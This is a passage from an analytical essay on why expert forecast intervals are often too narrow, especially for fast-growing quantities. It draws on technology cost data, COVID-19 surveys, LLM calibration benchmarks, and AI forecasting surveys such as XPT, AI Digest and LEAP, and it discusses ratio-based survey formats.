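The τ term comes from future noise, which adds K² to the expected squared error each year. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, which is estimated by averaging m noisy changes. That average has an expected squared error of K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies the error by τ and the squared error by τ².

Doubt about the trend adds as much uncertainty as future noise when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back, and it adds more beyond that point. Someone with only two years of growth figures for AI revenue passes that point in the third year of the forecast. If a forecaster with five years of data allows correctly for the noise but treats the estimated trend as certain, their 90 percent intervals will contain the true value 87 percent of the time one year ahead, 76 percent five years ahead and 54 percent twenty years ahead. Overprecision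 can therefore grow with the span even if the forecaster never confuses adding with multiplying.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by forecasting from past dates and comparing the forecasts with the costs that followed. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years for 53 technologies, basing each on five yearly changes in cost. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the model predicted, once they allowed for good years tending to follow good years. In their model, that tendency can widen an interval by at most about 40 percent on a log scale.

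They also found that fast-improving technologies are harder to predict, even when errors are measured as ratios. The price of American milk fell by about 2 percent a year, and in a typical year it was within about 2 percent of the trend. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by about 57 percent a year, and in a typical year it was off the trend by a factor of about 2.3. By the formula, for a five-year forecast based on five years of data, the upper end of a 90 percent interval should be about 1.2 times the lower end for milk and more than 5,000 times the lower end for sequencing. A forecaster used to products like milk could widen the range a hundredfold for sequencing and still make it far too narrow.

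A linear scale can hide how much an interval should widen. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* forecasts a solar electricity cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. These ranges show the expected error and are not confidence limits. In cents, the 2030 range is hardly wider (10.6 against 9), but its upper end is more than 27 times its lower end, compared with 4 times in 2020.

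Experts on energy costs seem to give ranges that are too narrow. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared past cost forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. The forecasts looked at most ten years ahead and came either from experts or from simple models that extrapolate costs over time or as more of the technology is installed. CMCC, a research centre, reports in its account of the study, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that the models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges were much more likely than the experts' to contain the actual cost. For costs in 2030, experts again gave generally narrower ranges than the models.

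These results are consistent with experts allowing too little for doubt about the trend, but they cannot confirm it. Part of the problem was that costs fell faster than almost anyone expected, so both experts and models gave medians that were too high for five of the six technologies. Six related technologies are also a small sample, and Meng and colleagues do not conclude that models generally beat experts. Their study did not include quantities that change slowly, so it cannot show whether experts are worse at forecasting fast-changing ones.

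Sometimes the trend changes. In 2015, Berkeley Lab, a research laboratory in California, surveyed experts about the future cost of wind power. By 2019 and 2020, costs had fallen below the experts' low estimates, which were supposed to have a 10 percent chance of being right. The laboratory estimates that over those five years the learning rate for onshore wind, the percentage by which costs fall each time cumulative capacity doubles, was two to four times its long-term average. Wind costs fell by far less than a factor of ten, however, so a change in trend can badly surprise experts even when the quantity doesn't span orders of magnitude.

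### Forecasts early in the pandemic

Epidemics can grow as much in weeks as technologies do in years. On 16 and 17 March 2020, McAndrew and Reich asked 18 experts in infectious disease modelling for the smallest, most likely and largest number of COVID-19 cases the United States would have reported by certain dates. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) later compared the answers with the outcomes. The experts' combined forecast for 22 March had an 80 percent interval of 7,061 to 24,180 cases, and the actual number was 33,404. For 29 March the interval was 10,500 to 81,500, and the actual number was 139,061.

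The survey's 80 percent level applied only to the combined forecast. People sometimes mistakenly cite the survey as showing that only 3 of 18 experts' 80 percent intervals contained the outcome. For 15 of the 18 experts, the outcome on 29 March was above the largest number they gave, but nobody had told them how sure to be of that number. Since all the experts were predicting the same event, their misses are not 15 separate failures.

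The misses suggest that the experts underestimated how fast cases would grow. The actual number of cases was 1.4 times the upper end of the combined interval on 22 March and 1.7 times a week later. If the experts had underestimated only the number of cases at the time of the forecast, they would have been off by the same factor on both dates.

But the same experts did better on a much longer-range question. Their combined 80 percent interval for American COVID-19 deaths in 2020 extended to 1.2 million and contained the eventual total of 379,705. The interval from a survey in early May, 118,000 to 1.2 million, also contained it. So experts can give intervals that span an order of magnitude, at least when the future is obviously uncertain. They may have been more overconfident about the following week because they thought it would be easy to predict.

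Forecasters can also overestimate growth. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of predictions for the 2014 Ebola outbreak, in which only 37 percent of the predictions came within 50 percent of the actual number of deaths. Four of seven "best case" predictions were too high. Raising the upper end of everyone's range, as the experience of COVID-19 might suggest, would not have helped with Ebola.

### Heavy tails and round numbers

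A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are more common than a bell curve would imply. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails in their forecast errors, which they measured in logarithms. But a forecaster with little data also has to estimate how noisy the quantity is, and that uncertainty has an effect similar to heavy tails. With only five yearly changes as data, a correct 90 percent interval is about 30 percent wider on a log scale than if the forecaster knew the noise exactly, and a 98 percent interval is about 60 percent wider. Heavy tails therefore affect the 5th and 95th fractiles less than they affect more extreme ones.

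If people base their ranges on a few remembered cases, heavy tails would not lower their hit rate but would make some misses much larger. The hit rate does not measure the size of a miss, which would matter to a planner who has to pay for the shortfall.

Round numbers are another possible cause, because the gaps between the most familiar ones become very large. An expert who finds $100 billion too low for the upper end might jump to $1 trillion. Suppose the correct 90 percent interval is 30 to 3,000, again with a lognormal distribution. An expert who rounds both ends inward to a power of ten gives 100 to 1,000, which would contain the true value only 59 percent of the time. Rounding outward gives 10 to 10,000, which would contain it 99 percent of the time. Rounding therefore lowers hit rates overall only if people tend to round inward. They might do so if they start from a best guess and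 stop at the first round number that seems far enough away, but the studies of interval forecasts described here did not test this.

### Counts compared with rates

If a wide span causes overprecision, people should do worse on open-ended counts than on rates that have a maximum. In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public about both. The experts, recruited through social media, were mostly statisticians, epidemiologists, mathematical modellers and clinicians. Each participant gave 75 percent intervals for the number of deaths and infections in the United Kingdom by the end of the year, and for deaths per 1,000 infections in the United Kingdom and worldwide. The experts' intervals contained the outcome in 175 of 402 cases (44 percent).

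| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Experts' typical error | Experts' hits | Public's hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | factor of 2.5 | 39 of 108 (36%) | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | factor of 3.2 | 40 of 100 (40%) | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 4.55 | 10 | factor of 2.0 | 41 of 98 (42%) | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | factor of 2.0 | 55 of 96 (57%) | 20% |

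The experts' intervals contained the outcome 38 percent of the time for the counts and 49 percent for the rates. Almost all of that difference comes from the British fatality rate, where the experts' median happened to be close to the outcome, so it isn't good evidence of an effect of scale. Their intervals contained the outcome about as often for the world fatality rate as for infections, even though their errors about infections were considerably larger. Among the public, the typical error was a factor of about 26 for infections and about 4 for deaths, but the intervals contained the outcome almost equally often.

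Plausible fatality rates also spanned more than an order of magnitude. In April 2020, an expert could reasonably have considered anything from 1 to 30 deaths per 1,000 infections, all far below the upper limit of 1,000 per 1,000. The outcomes were not independent either. Recchia and colleagues estimated infections by dividing deaths by an estimate of the British fatality rate, so a mistake in that estimate would affect the results for two of the four questions.

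The experiment by McKenzie and colleagues that compared students with IT professionals is a better test in one respect, because it included twenty questions about percentages and twenty about quantities without an upper limit. Experts' hit rates were nearly the same for both kinds, while novices did somewhat worse on the quantities without an upper limit. If a wide span were enough to make people more overprecise, the experts should have done worse on those questions too. Perhaps their knowledge helped them, since someone who works in IT at least knows that IBM's revenue is in the billions. If so, novices did worse because they didn't know roughly how large the answers were, which is less of a concern in a survey of specialists.

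### Language models and very large numbers

Researchers have also tested language models, which can answer far more questions than a panel of experts. It is unclear how closely the models' mistakes resemble people's, but the results help distinguish between some of the possible causes.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a test made up of questions that call for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The researchers asked small, inexpensive models for intervals whose ends were whole powers of ten. The models' 99 percent intervals contained the answer only about 65 percent of the time. Asking for more certainty made almost no difference for GPT-4o-mini, whose 90, 95 and 99 percent intervals contained the answer 63, 59 and 64 percent of the time, respectively.

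The models answered in powers of ten, which is already a log scale, so adding instead of multiplying cannot explain these misses. Epstein and colleagues also looked at the probability GPT-4o-mini gave to each power of ten as its answer, and these probabilities reflected some of the model's uncertainty. Intervals built from them had hit rates of 85, 89 and 90 percent at the three levels, much better than the intervals the model stated.

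Their explanation resembles the naive sampling model. They propose that a model bases its interval on only part of the full range of possibilities, covering perhaps 65 percent of the probability, as if that part were the whole. Its 99 percent interval would then contain the answer 99 percent of 65 percent of the time, or about 64 percent. Because the theory depends only on shares of probability, it predicts the same hit rate whether a quantity spans ten orders of magnitude or hardly varies. FermiEval has no questions about quantities that hardly vary, so it cannot show whether the models would have done better on them.

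*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) compares models' hit rates on numbers of different sizes. It tested 11 models by asking for 90 percent intervals on 1,000 questions about events between September 2025 and January 2026. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a hit rate of 79.1 percent. When the correct answer was between 1 and 10, most models had hit rates above 80 percent. When it was above 100,000, most had hit rates below 65 percent, and several were below 50 percent.

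This is the clearest sign of a scale effect in any of these studies, but a quantity can be large without its plausible values spanning a wide range. The population of Montreal is in the millions, yet forecasters know next year's figure to within a few percent. The size of a number also depends on its units. A question whose answer is 200,000 people falls in the top group, but the same question asked in thousands of people falls much lower, although the forecaster knows just as much. Questions with small answers may also be easier. If a question asks how many goals a team will score, an interval from 1 to 4 already covers most of the possibilities.

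Sorting questions by their answers introduces a further bias. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 90 percent intervals of 10 to 1,000 for the revenue of a hundred companies. About five companies will end up above 1,000, and all of them will be misses. Anyone who looked only at those companies would find a hit rate of zero and might conclude that the forecaster cannot handle large numbers. This bias probably explains only part of the decline that Qin and Andriushchenko found, since the quantities in their questions varied so widely in size. Sorting by the forecasters' medians would have avoided the bias.

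### Holding knowledge constant

No published experiment seems to have varied the span of a quantity while keeping people's knowledge of it the same. The claim that wide spans make people more overprecise therefore rests on comparisons between different questions, which also differ in familiarity and time horizon.

Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Hansson and colleagues have already taught people the incomes of invented companies and then asked for intervals. A researcher could give one group incomes spread evenly between 1 and 7, and another group the same companies with each income x replaced by 10ˣ, so that the incomes run from 10 to 10 million. The companies would rank the same in both groups. Coherent forecasters would have the same hit rate in both groups, as would people who reported the lowest and highest incomes they remembered.

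A lower hit rate in the second group would be evidence that span matters, provided both groups remembered the companies equally well. The direction of the misses would help explain the lower rate. Outcomes above the intervals would suggest that people had measured a distance below the middle and added the same amount above it, while outcomes below the intervals would suggest that they had trimmed a remembered range in ordinary units.

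Growth needs a separate test, in which researchers could show everyone the same record of a company's revenue, then ask some for an interval one year ahead and others for an interval five years ahead. If the hit rate were much lower for the five-year intervals, experts would probably need help working out how uncertainty about growth compounds over time, whatever scale they answered on.

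## How forecast intervals for AI quantities have fared

Several surveys have asked people to forecast AI quantities, and some of the answers can now be checked. Four of these surveys collected ranges. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 and a survey that the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini started in 2024 both asked for 90 percent intervals. The website AI Digest asked for 80 percent intervals in a survey about 2025. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, usually asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which give a 50 percent interval.

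### Spending on the largest AI experiment

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 89 were experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They worked in teams, argued in writing and revised their forecasts. For one question, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles for the most anyone would have spent on computing for a single AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

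Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, reports median forecasts for 2024 of $35 million from the superforecasters and $60 million from the experts. The superforecasters' median 5th and 95th percentiles were $10 million and $70 million. Only five to seven of the 14 to 19 experts who answered such questions specialised in AI.

Companies rarely publish such costs, and outside estimates can be disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers the first 38 questions to resolve, gives no outcome for this one. Existing estimates suggest the forecasts were too low. Hadshar points out that if OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in August 2022, as Epoch AI estimated, the superforecasters' median was already too low when the tournament closed that October. A similar question, Metaculus' *What will the most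 expensive AI training run be*, resolved at $178 million, inside a middle 50 percent range of $60 million to $214 million.

The two questions may differ in year and accounting, but $178 million is 2.5 times the superforecasters' median 95th percentile of $70 million. Half of the superforecasters put the upper end of their 90 percent intervals at $70 million or lower, so if the true 2024 figure was above that, at least half of their intervals missed it.

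The teams' written reasons, which Hadshar collects, help explain the low figures. Teams with lower forecasts started from current costs and applied a modest multiple. One team wrote that training costs had stayed at about $10 million for several years. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, cheaper computing and a shortage of text for training larger models. One team noted that if earlier growth had continued, spending would have reached $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies could afford. That was a good reason to expect slower growth, but the team concluded that costs had stopped rising.

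Much of the error may have come from underestimating current costs. The median forecast of $35 million is 3.5 times the $10 million that one team took as the current cost, and the same multiple of $50 million is $175 million. Forecasters could not have looked up the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, but they could have allowed for costs they didn't know about. The question counted unreleased models, and Ajeya Cotra had argued in 2020 that the largest unreleased models probably cost two to eight times as much as the largest published ones. According to Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the XPT forecasters did not raise this possibility.

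The superforecasters' range for spending also extended less far above the median than below it in ratio terms. Its lower end was a factor of 3.5 below the median, and its upper end was a factor of 2 above. Using a factor of 3.5 in both directions would have put the upper end at about $122 million, which could still have been too low.

The forecasters assumed slow growth between 2024 and 2050. Over that period, the superforecasters' 5th percentiles rise by 6.4 percent a year and their 95th percentiles by 11 percent. The experts' rise by 5.7 and 19.5 percent. Epoch AI, extrapolating past trends, used a range of 34 to 91 percent a year, entirely above both groups' ranges.

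| Superforecasters' forecast of spending | 5th fractile | Median | 95th fractile |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $10 million | $35 million | $70 million |
| End of 2050, from the implied growth rates | about $50 million | about $300 million | about $1 billion |

A typical superforecaster was about 95 percent sure that nobody would spend much more than $1 billion on computing for a single AI experiment by the end of 2050. Cotra forecast in 2020 that spending would reach that level by 2025, although she became less confident of this in 2022. In the Metaculus series, the median forecast for one of the later years is already $873 million.

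### Computing prices, test scores and carbon capture

The XPT forecasters also seem to have been too pessimistic about the price of computing. The superforecasters' 90 percent interval for 2024 works out at 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, an estimate of the actual figure was already above that range in 2023, meaning that computing was cheaper than the forecasters thought plausible. Some of them had used old price data and so unknowingly predicted that prices would rise from their current level. The comparison is rough because the tournament asked for a processor's retail price and analysts had to convert the answers.

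The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that forecasters gave to the results AI went on to achieve on tests of ability. Superforecasters gave 9.3 percent to AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 7.2 percent to its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Domain experts gave 21.4 and 25 percent. If these figures are the chances of a score at least that high, both results would lie outside a typical superforecaster's 80 percent interval but inside the 90 percent one. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and domain experts 8.6 percent, which would put it outside the superforecasters' 90 percent interval but inside the experts'.

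An earlier experiment found a similar pattern on the MATH benchmark. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from AI experts and superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes his finding that results fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

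The XPT forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and domain experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes, so the medians were too high by factors of 32 and 60. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the two groups' medians were $4.50 and $3.50 respectively. The forecasters expected rapid growth in carbon capture that did not happen, so their underestimate of a trend already under way in AI did not simply reflect caution about every new technology.

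The medians alone do not show how many intervals missed the outcome. For a superforecaster with a median of 0.32 million tonnes, a range extending by the same factor above and below the median would have had to run from 0.01 million to about 10 million tonnes to contain the outcome. Some participants may have given ranges that wide.

Across the 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than predicting no change. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. A good overall score in such a tournament is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting fast growth. The XPT question closest to AI's share of GDP covers software and information services as a percentage of American GDP, and it will not resolve until 2030.

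### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through X and its own newsletter, to forecast how AI would progress in 2025. Nearly three-quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. They also expected unusually fast progress, with half predicting that machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Participants could add an 80 percent interval to each numerical forecast, and Epoch AI reports how often these intervals contained the outcome.

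| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80 percent intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
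| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

Of all 906 intervals, 702 (77.5 percent) contained the outcome, close to the stated 80 percent. On the five tests of AI ability, the rate was 81.4 percent. The finance executives' 80 percent intervals for stock returns contained the outcome 36.3 percent of the time.

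Several limitations weaken this good result. Only about a third of the participants gave intervals, and they may have been the ones who understood the request best. Most of the test scores could not exceed 100 percent, so a forecaster could cover much of the possible range without naming an extreme figure. The 906 intervals concern only seven outcomes, several of them closely related. Epoch AI also revised the OSWorld outcome upward after publishing, so the hit rate for that question may be based on the earlier score of 66.3 percent.

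The median forecast for FrontierMath was very accurate partly by luck, because two opposite errors nearly cancelled out. During the survey period, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2 percent to about 25 percent. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 percent below the eventual score among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10 percent above it among those who answered afterwards.

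Some participants wrongly expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, since a model that was good at hacking would attract scrutiny. A forecast of a published score needs a range wide enough to cover uncertainty about what companies will choose to publish as well as about technical progress.

For revenue, the survey form listed a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure on the form. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, still well below the actual $30.4 billion. On a log scale, the old baseline would account for about half of the shortfall, and faster growth than participants expected would account for the rest. Epoch AI also concludes that the baseline was only part of the problem. Many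 participants wrote that they assumed revenue would double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

Confusion about the question probably mattered less. Someone who forecast total revenue for 2025, instead of the annualized rate at the end of the year, would have given too low a number. But of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly meant the annualized rate and only two meant the yearly total.

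The revenue intervals were not especially narrow. More than half of them contained $30.4 billion, nearly twice the group's median forecast. The seven Metaculus forecasters who had predicted the same total in 2024 came close to that figure, with a 75th percentile of $29.8 billion.

Intervals for public concern did better than those for revenue, even though the median forecast was off by a larger factor (3.2 times too high for public concern, 1.9 times too low for revenue). This is probably because public concern barely changed. It was about 0.4 percent when the survey began, so a forecaster who allowed for little change would have included the outcome of 0.625 percent. To include the revenue outcome, a forecaster had to allow for more than six times the number on the form. If people usually keep one end of their range near the current value, their intervals will work well for quantities that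 stall and badly for quantities that keep multiplying.

### When intervals are too far apart

*You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) invited readers to answer about thirty questions. Half asked for the probability of an event, and the other half asked for a range that the reader was 90 percent sure would contain the answer. On one question, no possible answer lay inside more than half of the ranges, so at least half were certain to miss whatever the outcome.

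Suppose ten people forecast a company's revenue. Five give a range of $20 billion to $60 billion, and five give $80 billion to $300 billion. The two ranges don't overlap, so the group's hit rate on this question cannot be higher than 50 percent. If revenue turns out to be $70 billion, it is zero.

The group's hit rate is the share of intervals that contain the true value, so it cannot exceed the largest share that overlap at any single value. An organiser can find this maximum as soon as the survey closes by sorting the ends of the intervals and counting how many intervals overlap at each point.

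One such question does not prove that the group is overconfident. Well-calibrated people miss 10 percent of the time on average, and their misses can cluster on a question that has misled half of them. But this can happen on at most one question in five in the long run, because if at least half the intervals missed more often than that, those questions alone would push the average miss rate above 10 percent. Out of 15 questions, then, three on which at most half the ranges overlap is about the most that calibrated forecasters should produce in the long run. An organiser also has to rule out simpler explanations, such as people reading the question differently or entering millions instead of billions.

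Checking whether intervals overlap can reveal overconfidence but can't rule it out, because intervals can overlap almost perfectly and still all miss the true value. Discussion can increase the overlap without adding much information. In the XPT, experts initially forecast much higher spending on AI experiments in 2030 than superforecasters did. After the two groups exchanged arguments, the experts lowered their forecasts and the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. Their ranges probably overlapped more as a result, but one of the arguments that persuaded the experts was that training costs had stopped rising.

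Carlini planned to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 to tell them how their predictions had held up. No one seems to have published hit rates for the group's 90 percent ranges yet.

### The expert panel and Todd's forecasts

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the first three rounds of LEAP, a monthly survey of 339 scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. The median expert expected annual private investment in AI worldwide to reach $260 billion by 2030, twice the $130 billion recorded for 2024, which implies growth of about 12 percent a year. The forecast may be less cautious than that rate suggests, because the data series can leave out data centres, companies' internal research and investment by publicly traded companies. The outcome won't be known for several years.

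The bands in LEAP's charts run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the experts' medians. They show how much the experts disagree, and Murphy and colleagues warn that they are not confidence intervals. If every expert gave a median of $260 billion and a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, the band would have no width. Across LEAP's questions, disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the total variation, and the experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts accounted for the rest.

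LEAP also had a problem with a baseline. The organisers told panellists that generative AI assisted 2 percent of American working hours, but the study behind that figure later revised it to a range of 1.6 to 6.6 percent, with a midpoint of 4.1. The median expert forecast 18 percent by 2030, with a 25th percentile of 9 percent. A ninefold rise from 2 percent gives 18 percent, but the same rise from 4.1 percent gives 37. When the present value is uncertain by a factor of four, a forecast for 2030 has to be at least that uncertain, unless the forecaster has an independent reason to expect a particular level.

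Some of LEAP's median forecasts have already proved too low. The median expert expected AI to score 75 percent on FrontierMath by 2030, and only 23 percent of experts had medians of 90 percent or more. Todd reports that AI reached 94 percent by September 2026. Most panellists also expected AI to reach a time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. The time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR, is here the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. These results don't show how many of the panellists' intervals missed.

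Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has published a score of Todd's own forecasts. Three outcomes fell inside the intervals and two fell outside, both because AI progressed faster than expected.

| Todd's forecast | Value forecast | Latest figure | Inside Todd's interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | No |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 | No |
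| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours (range about 5 to 9) | Over 3 hours, on track | Yes, provisionally |
| Work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Not stated | 5.7% | Yes |
| AI companies' revenue, end of 2026 | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Yes, provisionally |

Since LEAP asks for the 25th and 75th percentiles, these were presumably 50 percent intervals. A calibrated forecaster's 50 percent intervals would contain at least three of five outcomes half the time, so three hits in five is no sign that Todd's ranges were too narrow. If they had been 90 percent intervals, two misses in five would be stronger, though still weak, evidence of overconfidence. Todd attributes the low forecasts partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether AI's recent acceleration would last. Todd often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one, and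 the new trend continued.

Revenue has surprised even people who expected very fast progress. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then. Yet Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress overall was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. A forecaster can be too optimistic about AI in general and still underestimate its revenue. *AI 2027* gave a single path rather than a range, so its misses don't show whether anyone's intervals were too narrow.

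### Low medians and narrow intervals

Most of the surprises in this record came from medians that were too low. In the AI Digest survey, the hit rate was close to 80 percent for FrontierMath, where the median was almost exactly right, but well below that for revenue, where the median was too low by nearly half. For revenue, the participants seem to have centred intervals of roughly the right width on the wrong value, and one such outcome is not enough to show that their intervals are generally too narrow.

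The XPT's spending forecasts offer better evidence that intervals were too narrow, because one can compare their widths with each other without knowing any outcomes. The superforecasters' upper end was 7 times the lower end for 2024, about two years ahead, and only about 20 times for 2050, about 28 years ahead. If growth varied independently from year to year, the 2050 interval should have been about 3.6 times as wide as the 2024 interval on a log scale, with an upper end more than 1,000 times its lower end.

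That calculation overstates the problem somewhat. Part of the 2024 range reflected uncertainty about how much companies were already spending, which does not grow with time. But even if this made up half of that range's variance, the ratio for 2050 would still be about 170. Uncertainty about the long-run growth rate would raise the ratio further. The superforecasters may have believed that market forces would limit spending, and some argued that costs would level off, but they would have had to be very sure of this to justify a ratio of 20.

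Few true 90 percent intervals have a known outcome. In the XPT, the superforecasters' group intervals for spending and for the price of computing both appear to have missed. Outside estimates are the basis for judging both as misses, and both errors partly reflect the same failure to see how fast AI computing was changing. Carlini's readers have given many 90 percent ranges, but their hit rates are not public. The AI Digest results test 80 percent intervals, and LEAP can test only 50 percent intervals, which people may find easier to get right.

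## Choosing the scale on which experts answer

If people forecast fast-growing quantities badly because they add where they should multiply, a survey might help by asking for ratios. An expert with coherent probabilities would give the same fractiles on any scale, but people's answers probably depend on how a survey asks. In *Uncertain Judgements*, a review of methods for getting probabilities from experts, O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues (2006) conclude that people do not have such numbers ready in their heads. People form them "on the fly" when asked, and the context is likely to have a large influence.

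### Adding eight or doubling

Suppose that in December 2024 an expert forecasts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI one year later. The expert's best guess is $16 billion, the median in the AI Digest survey. If asked "give or take how many dollars?", the expert might add and subtract $8 billion, which gives a range of $8 billion to $24 billion. If asked "within what factor?", the expert might divide and multiply by 2, which gives $8 billion to $32 billion. Only the second range contains the actual outcome of $30.4 billion.

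The second range is also wider, which makes it more likely to contain the outcome, but width alone does not explain the result. An additive range of the same width would run from $4 billion to $28 billion and would still miss the actual revenue. Part of it would also fall below the roughly $6.4 billion that the companies were already earning.

This example relies on hindsight. With a factor of 1.8 instead of 2, the ratio range would have ended at $28.8 billion, below the actual revenue. If revenue had reached only $20 billion, both ranges would have contained it and the narrower one would have been more useful. The example illustrates how a ratio format puts more of the range's width above the best guess, but one high outcome cannot show that ratios give better intervals in general.

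### Ways to ask for a ratio

A survey can include questions about ratios without using the word "ratio". The table below shows the range of $8 billion to $32 billion in several formats, assuming that today's revenue is $6.4 billion.

| Format | Lower end | Median | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $8bn | $16bn | $32bn |
| Exponent (power of ten) | 9.90 | 10.20 | 10.51 |
| Multiple of today's revenue | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 |
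| Growth over the year | 25% | 150% | 400% |
| Doubling time | 37 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| Position on a log slider from $1bn to $1tn | 30% | 40% | 50% |

Exponents suit training compute because researchers in that field already write it as a power of ten. Experts can enter 10³⁰ operations as easily as 10²⁷. But exponents also make large differences look small. In the table, revenue doubles when the exponent rises from 10.20 to 10.51. Fractional exponents can be misread too. 10^26.5 is about 3.2 × 10²⁶, but people may take it for 5.5 × 10²⁶, the ordinary midpoint between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. Typing 27 instead of 26 multiplies an answer by ten. An organiser can suspect such a slip when one expert's entire interval is about ten times higher or lower than everyone else's, or a thousand times if the expert has confused millions with billions. Experts who don't use exponents at work are better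 off typing ordinary numbers, which the form can convert.

Almost any expert can answer with a multiple of today's value, and the answer is easy to compare with past growth. But a multiple doesn't show the resulting level, so an expert might predict two tenfold increases without noticing that they would take the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic from $105 billion to $10.5 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world economy.

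Any mistake in the starting value also carries over to answers given as multiples, as with the outdated $4.7 billion on the AI Digest form. With multiples of 1.25 and 5, that figure gives a range of $5.9 billion to $23.5 billion, which misses the outcome, while the correct $6.4 billion gives $8 billion to $32 billion, which contains it. If organisers later revise a starting value, they cannot tell without asking whether an expert would have kept the multiple or the dollar figure. Asking "What number would you multiply today's revenue by?" avoids the ambiguity of "three times more", which some people take to mean triple and others quadruple.

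Growth rates and doubling times suit people who follow a trend closely, such as investors or analysts of computing. By You and Bye's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue doubled about every seven months in 2024 and about every five and a half months in 2025. But doubling times have three drawbacks:

- They run backwards. A shorter doubling time means more revenue, so the 5th fractile of one is the 95th fractile of the other.
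- They break down when a quantity might not grow. An expert who sees a 10 percent chance of falling revenue has no sensible upper end to give.
- Adding and subtracting distorts them in the opposite direction from dollars. Over three years, a doubling time of six months, give or take two, means growth by a factor of 23 to 512 around a median of 64. The upper end is 8 times the median, while the lower end is only 2.8 times below it.

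Asking how many times the quantity will double by a given date removes all three drawbacks. An answer of zero means no growth, minus one means a fall by half, and a higher answer always means more revenue. For forecasts several years ahead, the question should cover growth over the whole period, because ranges for single years do not show whether high-growth years tend to follow one another.

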